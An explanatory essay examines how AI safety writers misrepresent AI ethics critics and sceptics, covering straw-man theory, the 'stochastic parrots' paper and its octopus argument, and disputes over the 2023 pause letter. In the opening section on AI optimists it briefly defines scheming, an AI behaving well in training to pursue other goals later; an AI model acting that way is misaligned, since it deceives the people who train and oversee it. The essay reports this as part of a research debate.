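# How AI safety writers misstate AI sceptics and AI ethics critics

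## Who the parties are and what counts as a straw man

Researchers and commentators disagree about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) matter most, how large they are and who should deal with them. Much of this disagreement reaches the public second-hand. When someone who fears that advanced AI could kill everybody writes an essay about people who do not fear this, many readers never look at what those people wrote. The essayist may misstate a critic's claim, its scope (which systems it covers, under what conditions, for how long and how strongly) or the critic's reasons for making it. Readers then wrongly believe that the essayist has answered the critic.

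### Four groups

AI safety writers are researchers, forum authors, newsletter writers and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI, up to human extinction. They worry that developers will build systems which pursue goals nobody intended and which nobody can stop, and many expect this soon. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lists three beliefs that are now common among them: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI (recursive self-improvement), that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every mental task, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. Prominent voices include Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in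 training the most powerful models. Williams's list fits some safety writers badly, because a person can doubt all three beliefs and still think the risk is worth devoting a career to.

AI ethics critics study the harm that companies and institutions do with AI systems already in use: biased decisions about jobs or credit, mistreatment of workers, and damage to the environment. Among the best known are the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They co-wrote the 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", and Gebru and another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs at Google around the time it appeared. Many of these critics reject the picture of AI as an emerging mind. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) complained in September that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" that month's public debate, and wrote that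 the panic over rogue machine minds and the utopian hype rest on the same broken metaphors. Others object to the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites several researchers who dispute the motives and the scientific standing of claims about AGI.

The normal technology thesis comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. They set it out in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" in a technical sense that includes electricity and the internet, and they oppose treating AI as something like a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reduces the thesis to the claim that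 a long causal chain lies between a gain in AI's abilities and any effect on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it. Institutions can therefore step in at many points. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about social effects that nobody can foresee, and they want societies resilient enough to absorb them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect abilities to keep improving quickly, and Narayanan has singled out a fully closed loop of self-improvement as the point where human control over AI could break down.

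AI optimists accept that AI may become very capable but think people can probably keep it under control. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two machine learning researchers, have argued this largely from the details of how developers train models, which is the kind of argument safety writers also make. In particular, they deny that training is likely to produce "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. They worry about overreaction, and Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause in AI development would probably backfire.

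These groups overlap, and their members often dislike the names. "AI sceptic" is the loosest label. It covers people who doubt claims about what current AI methods can do or will become, many of whom would not call themselves sceptics. Williams defends a "responsible" scepticism, which accepts that AI's abilities are growing fast and doubts only the speed and scale of what safety writers predict. He counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among its adherents, though another essay might treat Narayanan as the founder of a separate school. Not all critics of the AI industry side with Narayanan. Watters (2026) rejects the label "normal technology" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series of critical perspectives on AI in education. Kapoor and colleagues instead sort people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles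 in its way. On their chart, company heads who promise a century of progress in a few years share a corner with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow AI down.

### The ethics and safety stereotypes

The dispute between ethics critics and safety writers is older than the others, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) map it in detail in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. They begin by describing two stereotypes, which they don't endorse. The stereotypical "Ethics" camp cares about harms that are already happening, traces them to social causes, thinks the excitement over AI is unjustified and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical "Alignment" camp, named after the effort to make AI systems do what people want, cares about extinction. It treats the problem as technical, thinks the excitement is justified and sees the future as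 partly driven by competition that no individual can stop.

Some of the contrast is real. Bristow and colleagues trace much of it to one disagreement about probability. Safety people generally think that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build agents beyond all human control, while ethics people think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or nil. That estimate affects much else, including whether a listener believes that someone who warns of rogue AI is acting in good faith. The two sides also weigh harms differently, with safety research leaning towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics research giving priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

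Yet both sides think that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies. Plenty of people fit neither stereotype, because someone's view on whether AI will soon do most economically useful work doesn't determine their view on open-source models or the power of large companies. Bristow and colleagues also criticise the common terms. "Near-term" can make people who study discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will be around for a long time. "Safety", if it means only avoiding extinction, leaves out people harmed by biased policing.

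Readers cannot check some of their evidence for misquotation. They say in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural (Extended Abstract)* that they relied heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts, and in the full paper they withheld several references to protect individuals. One withheld reference is their source for the charge that safety people dismiss ethics concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues", so readers cannot look up who wrote that or in what context.

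Critics also misstate safety writers. Bristow and colleagues, for example, report objections that "TESCREAL", Gebru and Émile Torres's acronym for seven movements from transhumanism to longtermism, lumps together distinct ideas. In the cases that follow, safety writers misstate critics.

### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's position that is easier to refute than the real one. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *The straw man fallacy* (1996), found no logic textbook that listed the fallacy before 1956. He adopts a definition that requires three things: one person attributes a position to another, the other person actually holds a different position, and the first criticises the attributed position as though the other held it. Someone who cites Einstein's physics as proof that morality is relative misrepresents Einstein but does not make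 a straw man of him, because the aim is to borrow his authority rather than refute him. The definition does not require bad intent, and Stevens (2021) points out in *Fooling the Victim* that a straw man can come from carelessness or an innocent misunderstanding.

The familiar kind of straw man distorts what the other side said. For example, a tenant asks for more heating in the evenings, and the landlord replies that heating the building day and night would be ruinously expensive.

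A writer can also mislead while quoting opponents accurately. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) identified a form of straw man that works by selection. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) explains that the writer picks a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents how strong the opposition is in general. Philosophers now call this a weak man. Suppose a council receives forty objections to a new road and answers only one of the weakest, that construction noise will frighten someone's pet. Even if that answer is correct, the council misleads people when it announces that it has dealt with the objections.

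Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, describe the hollow man as a silly position that the speaker makes up entirely and attributes to a vaguely defined opponent, often with the words "some say". For example, a newspaper columnist might write that some parents think a child should never hear the word "no", without naming any such parent.

It is sometimes fine to select or simplify an opponent's arguments. Aikin and Casey call it a fallacy when the speaker uses it to end the argument too early and portray the opponent as someone not worth hearing. A writer who says "this is the worst of their arguments, and it is popular, so I will clear it away first" has done nothing wrong.

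A writer can also misrepresent a group by taking one premise from some members and another from others, then attributing the joint conclusion to everyone, though perhaps no member accepts both premises. The logician Augustus De Morgan noticed this in 1847, and Walton revives the point. For example, a writer could combine an ethics critic's view that language models have no grasp of meaning with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society will absorb AI slowly, and conclude that "the sceptics" expect nothing much to happen. But the ethics critic thinks serious harm is already happening, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity.

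### Five questions to ask of a summary

To judge whether a summary misstates a critic, a reader needs to know five things:

1. What did the critic write, with the qualifications that stood around it?
2. What does the summariser report the critic as claiming?
3. If the two differ, is the difference a valid inference from the critic's view, and does the summariser mark it as an inference?
4. What did the critic reply?
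5. What did the summariser answer, or correct?

The original wording comes first because, as Walton argues, a speaker's exact words in context are the ultimate evidence of the speaker's position. When the words allow several readings and the speaker is not there to respond, Walton would give the speaker the benefit of the doubt. Some cases remain ambiguous even then, so the verdict on them has to be conditional.

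Inference needs its own question because much good criticism goes beyond what the opponent said. John Locke described the practice as pressing someone "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions", and Walton calls it inherently reasonable. If a critic's view implies something absurd, a summariser may say so, provided readers can tell the critic's view from the summariser's inference. The inference must also start from something the critic accepts. In one of Walton's examples, Bob holds moderate views on pollution laws, and Arlene tells him that people like him want the planet as it was hundreds of years ago and that he is "therefore" committed to abolishing private property and industry. Arlene makes it clear that she is drawing an inference, but Bob never accepted its premise.

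An author who protests "I never said that" gives evidence of a misreading, since authors know best what they think now. But Walton adds that authors remain bound by what they said before, and people under attack have reason to remember their claims as milder than they were. Defenders can also replace a weak claim with a stronger one, which Aikin and Casey call an "iron man". In their American example, the Republican politician Eric Cantor falsely denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor with the more defensible claim that taxes were lower overall by the end of Reagan's presidency, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty. If readers accept the improved version as the original, a fair critic appears to have attacked a straw man.

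Sometimes the record cannot settle the matter because the key word has no fixed meaning. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, imagines a job candidate who claims to have written "a number of books". A member of the hiring committee finds only one with the candidate as sole or first author. The candidate tells the committee not to twist his words, since he also meant co-authored books, one accepted but not yet published, and one he has yet to submit. Neither has falsified anything, but they disagree about what should count as a book, and appealing to what the candidate "really" meant will not end the argument. Words like "understand", "control" and "normal" are at least as open to different readings, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suspect that the word "normal" misled some readers.

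An author's silence doesn't prove that a description of their view is accurate. Stevens shows that people can fall for straw men of their own views, for instance when they worked out their reasons long ago, have forgotten some of the steps, and accept an opponent's account of what those reasons were.

A critic can be misquoted and still be wrong. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction, put the chance of an AI reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. An AI reached that score in July 2025. It would be a misstatement to write that these forecasters had called it impossible, but correcting it would not make their forecast any better.

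## How the "stochastic parrots" paper became a claim about what AI cannot do

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 conference paper about the drawbacks of building ever larger language models. A language model is a program that learns to assign a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Very little of the paper is about the parrot comparison, but five years later people use the phrase as a verdict on AI in general. When an AI system does something impressive, someone usually says that the parrot theory has failed.

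### Ten pages about the cost of scale

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models can be too big. Developers were quickly making them bigger. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion.

The paper starts with the carbon emissions and financial cost of training language models. Earlier researchers had estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for a good design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. A tiny gain on a standard translation score could add $150,000 in computing costs. Bender and colleagues ask whether people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of English models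 when nobody builds comparable ones for their language, Dhivehi.

In a long section on training data, Bender and colleagues argue that a large collection of web text is not necessarily diverse, because some people write far more of it than others. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another collection removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of those words relate to sex, so the filter also removed text from websites that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. Models trained on such data learn its prejudices. BERT, for example, linked mentions of disabled people with more negative words. Because hardly anyone documents these collections, outsiders cannot trace where a prejudice came from. Bender and colleagues want developers to collect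 only as much text as they can afford to document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that researchers were wasting effort. Large models were beating tests meant to measure language understanding, and laboratories responded by writing more tests. The paper asks whether anyone has learned how to build a machine that understands if a model can "cheat its way through" the tests by manipulating the forms of words.

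Bender and colleagues argue that people who read a text build a picture of whoever wrote it and what that person meant, even when a program produced it. The text seems coherent because the reader supplies the coherence. A language model, they write, is "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has seen in its training data, according to how probably they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" (pp. 616–617). Apart from the title and headings, the phrase occurs only once more, near the end, in a discussion of speech recognition. Language models help turn speech into captions for deaf people, and Bender and colleagues ask how to limit the harms of models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping them for captioning. So the phrase partly describes a use of language models, which is producing text for people to read.

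Several of the harms they describe next depend on the text being convincing. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with invented sympathisers. Someone who thought language models were feeble would have little reason to worry about either. Bender (2025), summarising the paper on lecture slides, listed five concerns, none of which is a limit on what a model can do: environmental harm, financial cost, bad and undocumented data, the reproduction of oppression, and the power of synthetic text to mislead.

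The paper became famous before it came out. Bender (2022) recounted in a talk that it grew from a Twitter conversation with Gebru, who was then helping to lead Google's AI ethics team, and that four more co-authors joined from Google. Late in 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Stochastic parrot*, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, explained that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". Gebru set conditions for complying and offered to leave if Google refused them. Google treated the offer as a resignation, but Gebru says she was fired. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, in February 2021, and the published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots* lists several press reports from the first days of December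 2020, three months before the conference where the paper was published, so many people first heard of the paper through news about Google.

### The octopus

The parrot sentence rests on an argument Bender made a year earlier with the computational linguist Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. Bender and Koller distinguish meaning from form, which is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the intention a speaker uses it to convey. Understanding e means recovering i, which concerns something outside language. For example, someone who says "it's stuffy in here" may want a window opened, and a listener has to work that out to understand them. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained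 on text alone cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it notices statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult and asks B to build one and report back. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, though a vague reply such as "great job!" might satisfy A, who would supply the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks urgently how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview published on 30 June 2026, that the animal was originally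 a dolphin. Koller proposed the octopus because its surroundings are less like ours.

The octopus story combines a claim that follows from a definition with one that can be tested. By the definition, a system that never connects words to the world doesn't understand them, however well it answers. The story also says the octopus cannot give useful advice about bears, and anyone can check whether language models have the same trouble. Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 themselves by giving it the bear message, and it returned useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible ones, though developers train them on a large part of the web, which has plenty of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people.

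### Three readings that Bender rejects

In May 2026 Bender published a post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, objecting to three common readings: that the phrase is a statement about "AI", that it means language models are "just" parrots, and that the paper was a hypothesis that later progress has disproved. She gathered these from online discussion in general and named nobody, so the post is not evidence that AI safety writers in particular misread the phrase or the paper. No clear example from a named safety writer has turned up for any of the three. The nearest is *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety writers publish.

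The text of the paper supports Bender on "AI", because it is about language models, which it defines as systems that learn by predicting pieces of text. Bender avoids the term "AI", and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. Mitchell made the same correction for a different reason in a 2026 post headed *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*, arguing that an AI system contains more than a language model and that the phrase fits only the model. The LessWrong author had tested the parrot claim against systems that use tools, store notes outside the model and work through problems in steps. After reading Mitchell's post, the author added a note saying that the difference between a model and a system was "a distinction I didn't draw".

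Bender has blurred the paper's scope too. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* (June 2026) introduces her as a critic of the hype around models "like ChatGPT" and reports her as saying that these systems don't reason or create. But training a model to predict text is only the first stage of making a product like ChatGPT. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) says that "stochastic parrot" was coined for models that had been through only the first stage, and that these are "nothing like today's". The article is right about the scope of the 2021 paper, but its readers would have some grounds for thinking that Bender applies the phrase more widely. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on AI who admires the paper, has been more cautious. In *On flocks*,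 Salvaggio recalls "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for systems of AI agents, and prefers to call them "stochastic flocks".

The definition of "stochastic parrot" does not contain the word "just". Mitchell explains that "stochastic" refers partly to randomness in training and partly to chance in how a model picks its next words, and that developers don't design models to repeat text verbatim. Bender told IEEE Spectrum that other people had taken up the phrase as a put-down, which was never the intention. According to Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, the phrase spread particularly "among those who wished to minimize" what ChatGPT could accomplish. So the dismissive reading came from admirers of the phrase as well as from opponents.

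Still, "just" is a small step from the original sentence. Bender and colleagues begin it with "Contrary to how it may seem", and they say that the stitching is haphazard and makes no reference to meaning, so a reader has some basis for concluding that nothing more is going on inside. *Against LLM reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where safety writers also gather, discusses "stochastic parrots" next to "pattern matchers" and "look-up tables". It grants that training on next-word prediction shapes what a model writes, but points out that nobody knows whether prediction describes how the model works inside, or which abilities can arise from such training. That is a fair warning about how people use these labels, whether or not the 2021 paper said anything about future abilities.

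It is harder to say whether the paper contains a hypothesis. Bender regards the phrase as a description, and the paper doesn't list feats that models will never perform. Its authors expected developers to keep building bigger models as long as size went with better performance. But a description can still be false, and the sentences just before the parrot passage deny that the text a model generates is grounded in an intention to communicate, in any model of the world, or in any model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through these denials line by line as a sympathetic reader and doesn't find them equally convincing. Salvaggio accepts the denial of intention, but finds the one about the reader's mind the hardest to accept, because companies spend so much effort fitting a model's answers to an imagined reader.

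Researchers have tested the claim that language models have no model of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered this internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Salvaggio would presumably call this a model of a closed system, not of the world we live in. But "any model of the world" is strong wording, and anyone who wants to keep it after the Othello experiment has to say what kind of model would count.

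"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also appeals to experiments. It says that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in these systems, and that researchers can show this by removing accidental clues from the test data. In one study it cites, from 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had BERT choose the missing premise of an argument from two options. BERT got up to 77 per cent right, close to the score of untrained people, but it was relying on words such as "not", which happened to appear more often in correct options. Once Niven and Kao balanced the data so that these clues no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing. This was good evidence about BERT, but if the claim rests on such tests, later models could provide evidence against it by passing tests that have no such clues.

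Calling the paper "a hypothesis since disproved" is wrong about much of it and partly right about some of it. No mathematical result bears on who is harmed by carbon emissions or whether developers document their data. SE Gyges, who isn't clearly a safety writer, handles this better than most opponents. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges says the paper should have been at least two papers, accepts many of the ethical concerns, and attacks only the claim in the title, calling it "either irrelevant or completely wrong".

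### Seven parrots

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* agrees that people have been arguing about several claims at once, and tries to separate them. It lists seven and gives a verdict on each. The last column compares each claim with the 2021 text.

| Version | Claim | Verdict in the post | Is it in the 2021 paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Models are Markov chains over words | Dead | No; the paper contrasts older models of that kind with newer ones |
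| Optimization-artifact | What looks like skill is brittle pattern-matching | Ill or dead | Yes, in the passage about clues in test data |
| Unreasoning | Models lack the right inner process for reasoning | Ill or dead | Partly; the authors deny understanding and say little about reasoning |
| Frozen | Models cannot really change their beliefs | Dead | No; the authors worry that training text goes out of date |
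| Teleological | Models have no real goals | Ill | Only for the goal of communicating |
| Social-normative | Models cannot answer for what they say | Caged and unkillable | Yes, repeatedly |
| Spiritual | Models lack something that no computation can supply | Unkillable | No |

Much of the post is careful. Its author credits Bender and colleagues with spotting real problems early, and admits that philosophical precision may be unfair to ask of a paper meant mainly to warn people about practical dangers. The entry on accountability is also faithful to the original. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest asking whether a system, or the organisation that deploys it, has "accountability for the truth of the utterances produced". The post's author replies that society decides whether to treat a machine as someone who can be held to their word, and that refusing to do so is not evidence about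 whether the machine can reason. Bender and colleagues could agree with that and still object to text for which no one is responsible.

The "frozen" entry treats Bender and colleagues less well. According to the post, critics who said that models cannot update their beliefs were ignoring in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in the prompt. The post excuses Bender and colleagues because the evidence came out after their paper. But their paper does mention that models can learn a task from a few examples, or from none. It describes this as retraining on very small datasets, which is wrong for GPT-3, since examples in a prompt don't change its parameters. They also had a different worry about frozen models, which was that a model trained on old text would preserve old attitudes after a social movement had changed how people speak.

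The post also makes the political charge that those who use the phrase form a "conflationary alliance", Andrew Critch's term for a coalition held together by a word that its members understand differently. One critic may use "stochastic parrot" to mean that the models are simple and another to mean that nobody is accountable for them, so they seem to agree. The post adds that a critic who loses the argument on one meaning can quietly switch to another, though it allows that this need not be deliberate.

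The first half of the charge holds up. People do mean different things by the phrase, and even Salvaggio admits to being unsure what it is supposed to mean. The second half is that people who lose the argument on one meaning switch to another, but the post gives no example of anyone doing this. Its footnotes are also evidence against an alliance. According to them, Bender regards artificial general intelligence as a con, whereas Mitchell and Gebru have each written about general or autonomous systems as a danger. They published these views under their own names, so they were not hiding their differences. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who likes the phrase, goes further and makes a specific prediction that could publicly turn out wrong. He at one point put the chance that current methods will fail to scale to general intelligence at about 90 per cent.

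### Was the parrot a Markov chain?

The most serious misreading in the post concerns Markov chains. A Markov chain is a process in which the next step depends only on the present state, as in a board game where your next square depends on where you are and what you roll, and not on how you got there. The early language models known as n-gram models work this way. They look at the last few words and consult a table of counts:

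P(next word | last n words) = (times those n words came before that next word) ÷ (times those n words appeared)

If "cup of" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "tea" follows it 300 times, the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.3. If the last few words never appeared together in training, the table has no entry for them and the model has to use a shorter phrase.

The post's author thinks the parrot definition "describes Markov chains, not transformer models". The transformer is the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since. A commenter under the post disagrees and sees no reason to think the 2021 paper equates transformers with Markov chains. The commenter reads Bender and colleagues as claiming only that a model that has just finished its first stage of training predicts the next piece of text from what came before. The commenter considers that correct,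 though no longer true of models that have had further training.

The paper supports the commenter. It describes the move from n-gram models to transformers in some detail, saying that n-gram models usually look back five words or fewer, while transformers take in far more and can produce text that seems coherent "even over paragraphs". It does put both in one family, because both learn to predict text, and it applies an older criticism of n-gram models to transformers. The phrase "haphazardly stitching" also sounds a good deal like a description of an n-gram model. The post's reading is therefore understandable, but the paper's account of transformers contradicts it.

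The label matters less than the post suggests. A transformer with a fixed window of text also meets the textbook definition of a Markov chain if the whole window counts as the present state. It differs from a Markov chain built from a table of counts in how it arrives at the probabilities. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces of words and a window of 2,048 of them. A table covering every possible window would need 50,000 multiplied by itself 2,048 times, or more than 10^9,600 rows. No table could be that big, and almost every row would be empty, so training has to find a rule that also works for text the model has never seen. The two sides disagree about whether that rule deserves to be called understanding, and calling the model Markovian, or refusing to, doesn't support either side.

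### "Three plus five equals"

The same commenter supplied the strongest evidence against the critics. In an appendix to the octopus paper, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and it failed. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM". This is a testable claim about what a whole class of systems can do.

There was already evidence against the claim when they presented it. In May 2020, some weeks before the conference, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI published the paper that introduced GPT-3. They gave the model a few worked examples and asked it to add numbers. It got every two-digit sum right, and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, they searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found 17. Later systems have gone much further.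 The LessWrong post cites contest and research mathematics, and in 2025 one system reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result the superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

The word "pure" rules out some of the evidence against the claim. An Olympiad system has had a lot of training beyond text prediction, and a chatbot that passes a sum to a calculator isn't evidence of what a language model can do alone. But Bender and Koller used "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict text, and GPT-3 was such a system when Brown and colleagues tested it. It had no calculator and no training on human ratings, so its results still count against the claim.

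A better defence is that a correct answer doesn't show understanding. That is right by Bender and Koller's definition, since GPT-3 might produce "eight" without connecting the word to eight of anything. But the appendix was about completing the phrase, and pure language models complete it. Another possible defence comes from the body of their paper, where they grant that computer code often comes with tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a learner could learn some meaning from them. Written sums might work in the same way. However, they add that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise the tests, and nobody equipped GPT-3 to recognise sums.

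The failed prediction undermines the step from "this system has no access to meaning" to "so it will fail at this task", but it doesn't refute the definition. Anyone who still accepts the definition has to stop using it to forecast failures. The commenter thinks many sceptics have done roughly this, and now treat as true by definition what they once offered as a theory about the world. A safety writer who presents a new proof as a refutation of the octopus argument has therefore refuted only the forecast. Bender made that forecast with one other person. Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the parrots paper with her, had no part in the appendix, and the sum doesn't appear in the parrots paper.

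Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook and one of the best-known academics warning about machines that people cannot control, praised the octopus paper in an email in 2020. He evidently saw no conflict between worrying about future machines and doubting that text alone would teach them meaning, though his praise doesn't commit him to the paper's appendix, and models have changed a great deal since then. The 2023 pause letter, which Russell signed, cites the parrots paper. Among the critics, Mitchell co-wrote a 2025 paper arguing, on safety grounds, that nobody should build fully autonomous AI agents.

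## The 2023 pause letter and the objection that extinction risk is a distraction

The first footnote of the 2023 pause letter cites the parrots paper first. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released the letter at the end of March, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Four of the paper's authors publicly rejected the letter, arguing that talk of future machine minds draws attention away from harm that companies are doing now. Many other critics made the same objection that year, and safety writers have been rebutting it ever since.

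### A footnote with twelve works

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens by saying that "extensive research" has shown that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The footnote to this sentence lists twelve works. Most concern advanced AI that people might fail to control, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and a book by the institute's own president, the physicist Max Tegmark. A few cover other subjects, such as the effect of language models on jobs.

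The paper by Bender and colleagues supports only the half of that sentence about risks to society, which it covers from carbon emissions to text that deceives people. It offers no evidence about systems with human-competitive intelligence, because it describes language models as having no understanding at all. A reader who followed the footnote for such evidence would instead find a warning against overrating machines, since part of the harm the paper describes arises when people wrongly sense a mind behind the text.

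The Future of Life Institute could fairly have cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in a more suitable passage of its letter, where it described the pause as a step back from a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". "Stochastic Parrots", published by Bender and colleagues in 2021, had asked whether language models could be too big.

Three days after the letter became public, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, and said they had proposed some of these themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations. They wanted laws that make companies document their training data and take responsibility for their products' outputs, and they wanted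 gig workers, artists and others whom AI already affects to have a say. They didn't complain about the footnote, but they put "human-competitive intelligence" in quotation marks and called the risks hypothetical.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an assistant professor at the University of Connecticut, objected to the letter's use of her work. The letter's footnote lists "Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor", a 2022 paper she wrote with Benjamin Bucknall. They argued that AI already in use could affect people's decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other threats to human survival. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she says that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

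Tegmark defended the citations in the same article. "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," he said, adding that it did not mean they endorsed the letter. That is a sensible standard, but the citation of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not meet it, because Bender and her co-authors did not endorse the sentence and nothing in their paper suggests they would have.

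Dori-Hacohen's case is closer. If today's AI can make nuclear war more likely, more capable AI presumably can too, so she could accept the sentence as true. But she objects that readers would take it to mean the danger begins when machines rival people, while she argues in her paper that it has already begun.

Tegmark's standard is also stricter than usual. Scholars usually cite a work because it contains evidence for a claim, whatever its authors think of the claim. Even by the usual standard, the parrots paper supports only half the sentence. The institute could have fixed this by writing two sentences with separate footnotes, one about harm from existing language models and one about the danger from more capable systems, but the version dated 5 May still has both papers in the same footnote.

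The institute misjudged the scope of Bender and colleagues' findings, using research on the language models of 2021 as evidence about machines that compete with people. This was not a straw man in Walton's sense, because the institute cited them as an authority rather than attacking them.

### Where the authors' statement overshoots

Gebru and her co-authors misdescribed the letter in turn. "The letter addresses none of the ongoing harms from these systems," they wrote, and named three: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They are right about the first, since the letter doesn't mention underpaid data workers or companies taking artists' work. But it addresses the second when it asks whether machines should be allowed to "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and proposes watermarking,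 which their statement had quoted with approval two sentences before making this charge. It addresses the third when it says that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, which the statement also quotes with approval. The letter also calls for liability when AI causes harm.

The word "ongoing" makes their claim somewhat easier to defend, because the letter asks whether people *should* let machines flood the information channels, as though this still lay ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor made that point more carefully in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published within days of the letter. They agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs were three of the main risks of AI, but thought the letter had picked a speculative version of each. For example, it warned of deliberate propaganda, when they thought the existing problem was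 people trusting error-prone output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

In a footnote to the statement, Gebru and her co-authors make a further error. They accuse the letter of listing eugenics as "only" potentially catastrophic. The letter does list eugenics, along with human cloning, among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects on society" that society has paused, but Gebru and her co-authors added the word "only". They also make the better objection that eugenics never stopped, so it is a poor example of a successful pause.

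The critics' reply also attributes to the letter the idea that AI's future is fixed and that people must adapt to it. The letter does speak of giving society "a chance to adapt", but its central proposal is a pause, which assumes that people can choose to stop. Both the letter and the reply treat the race between companies as something people can change.

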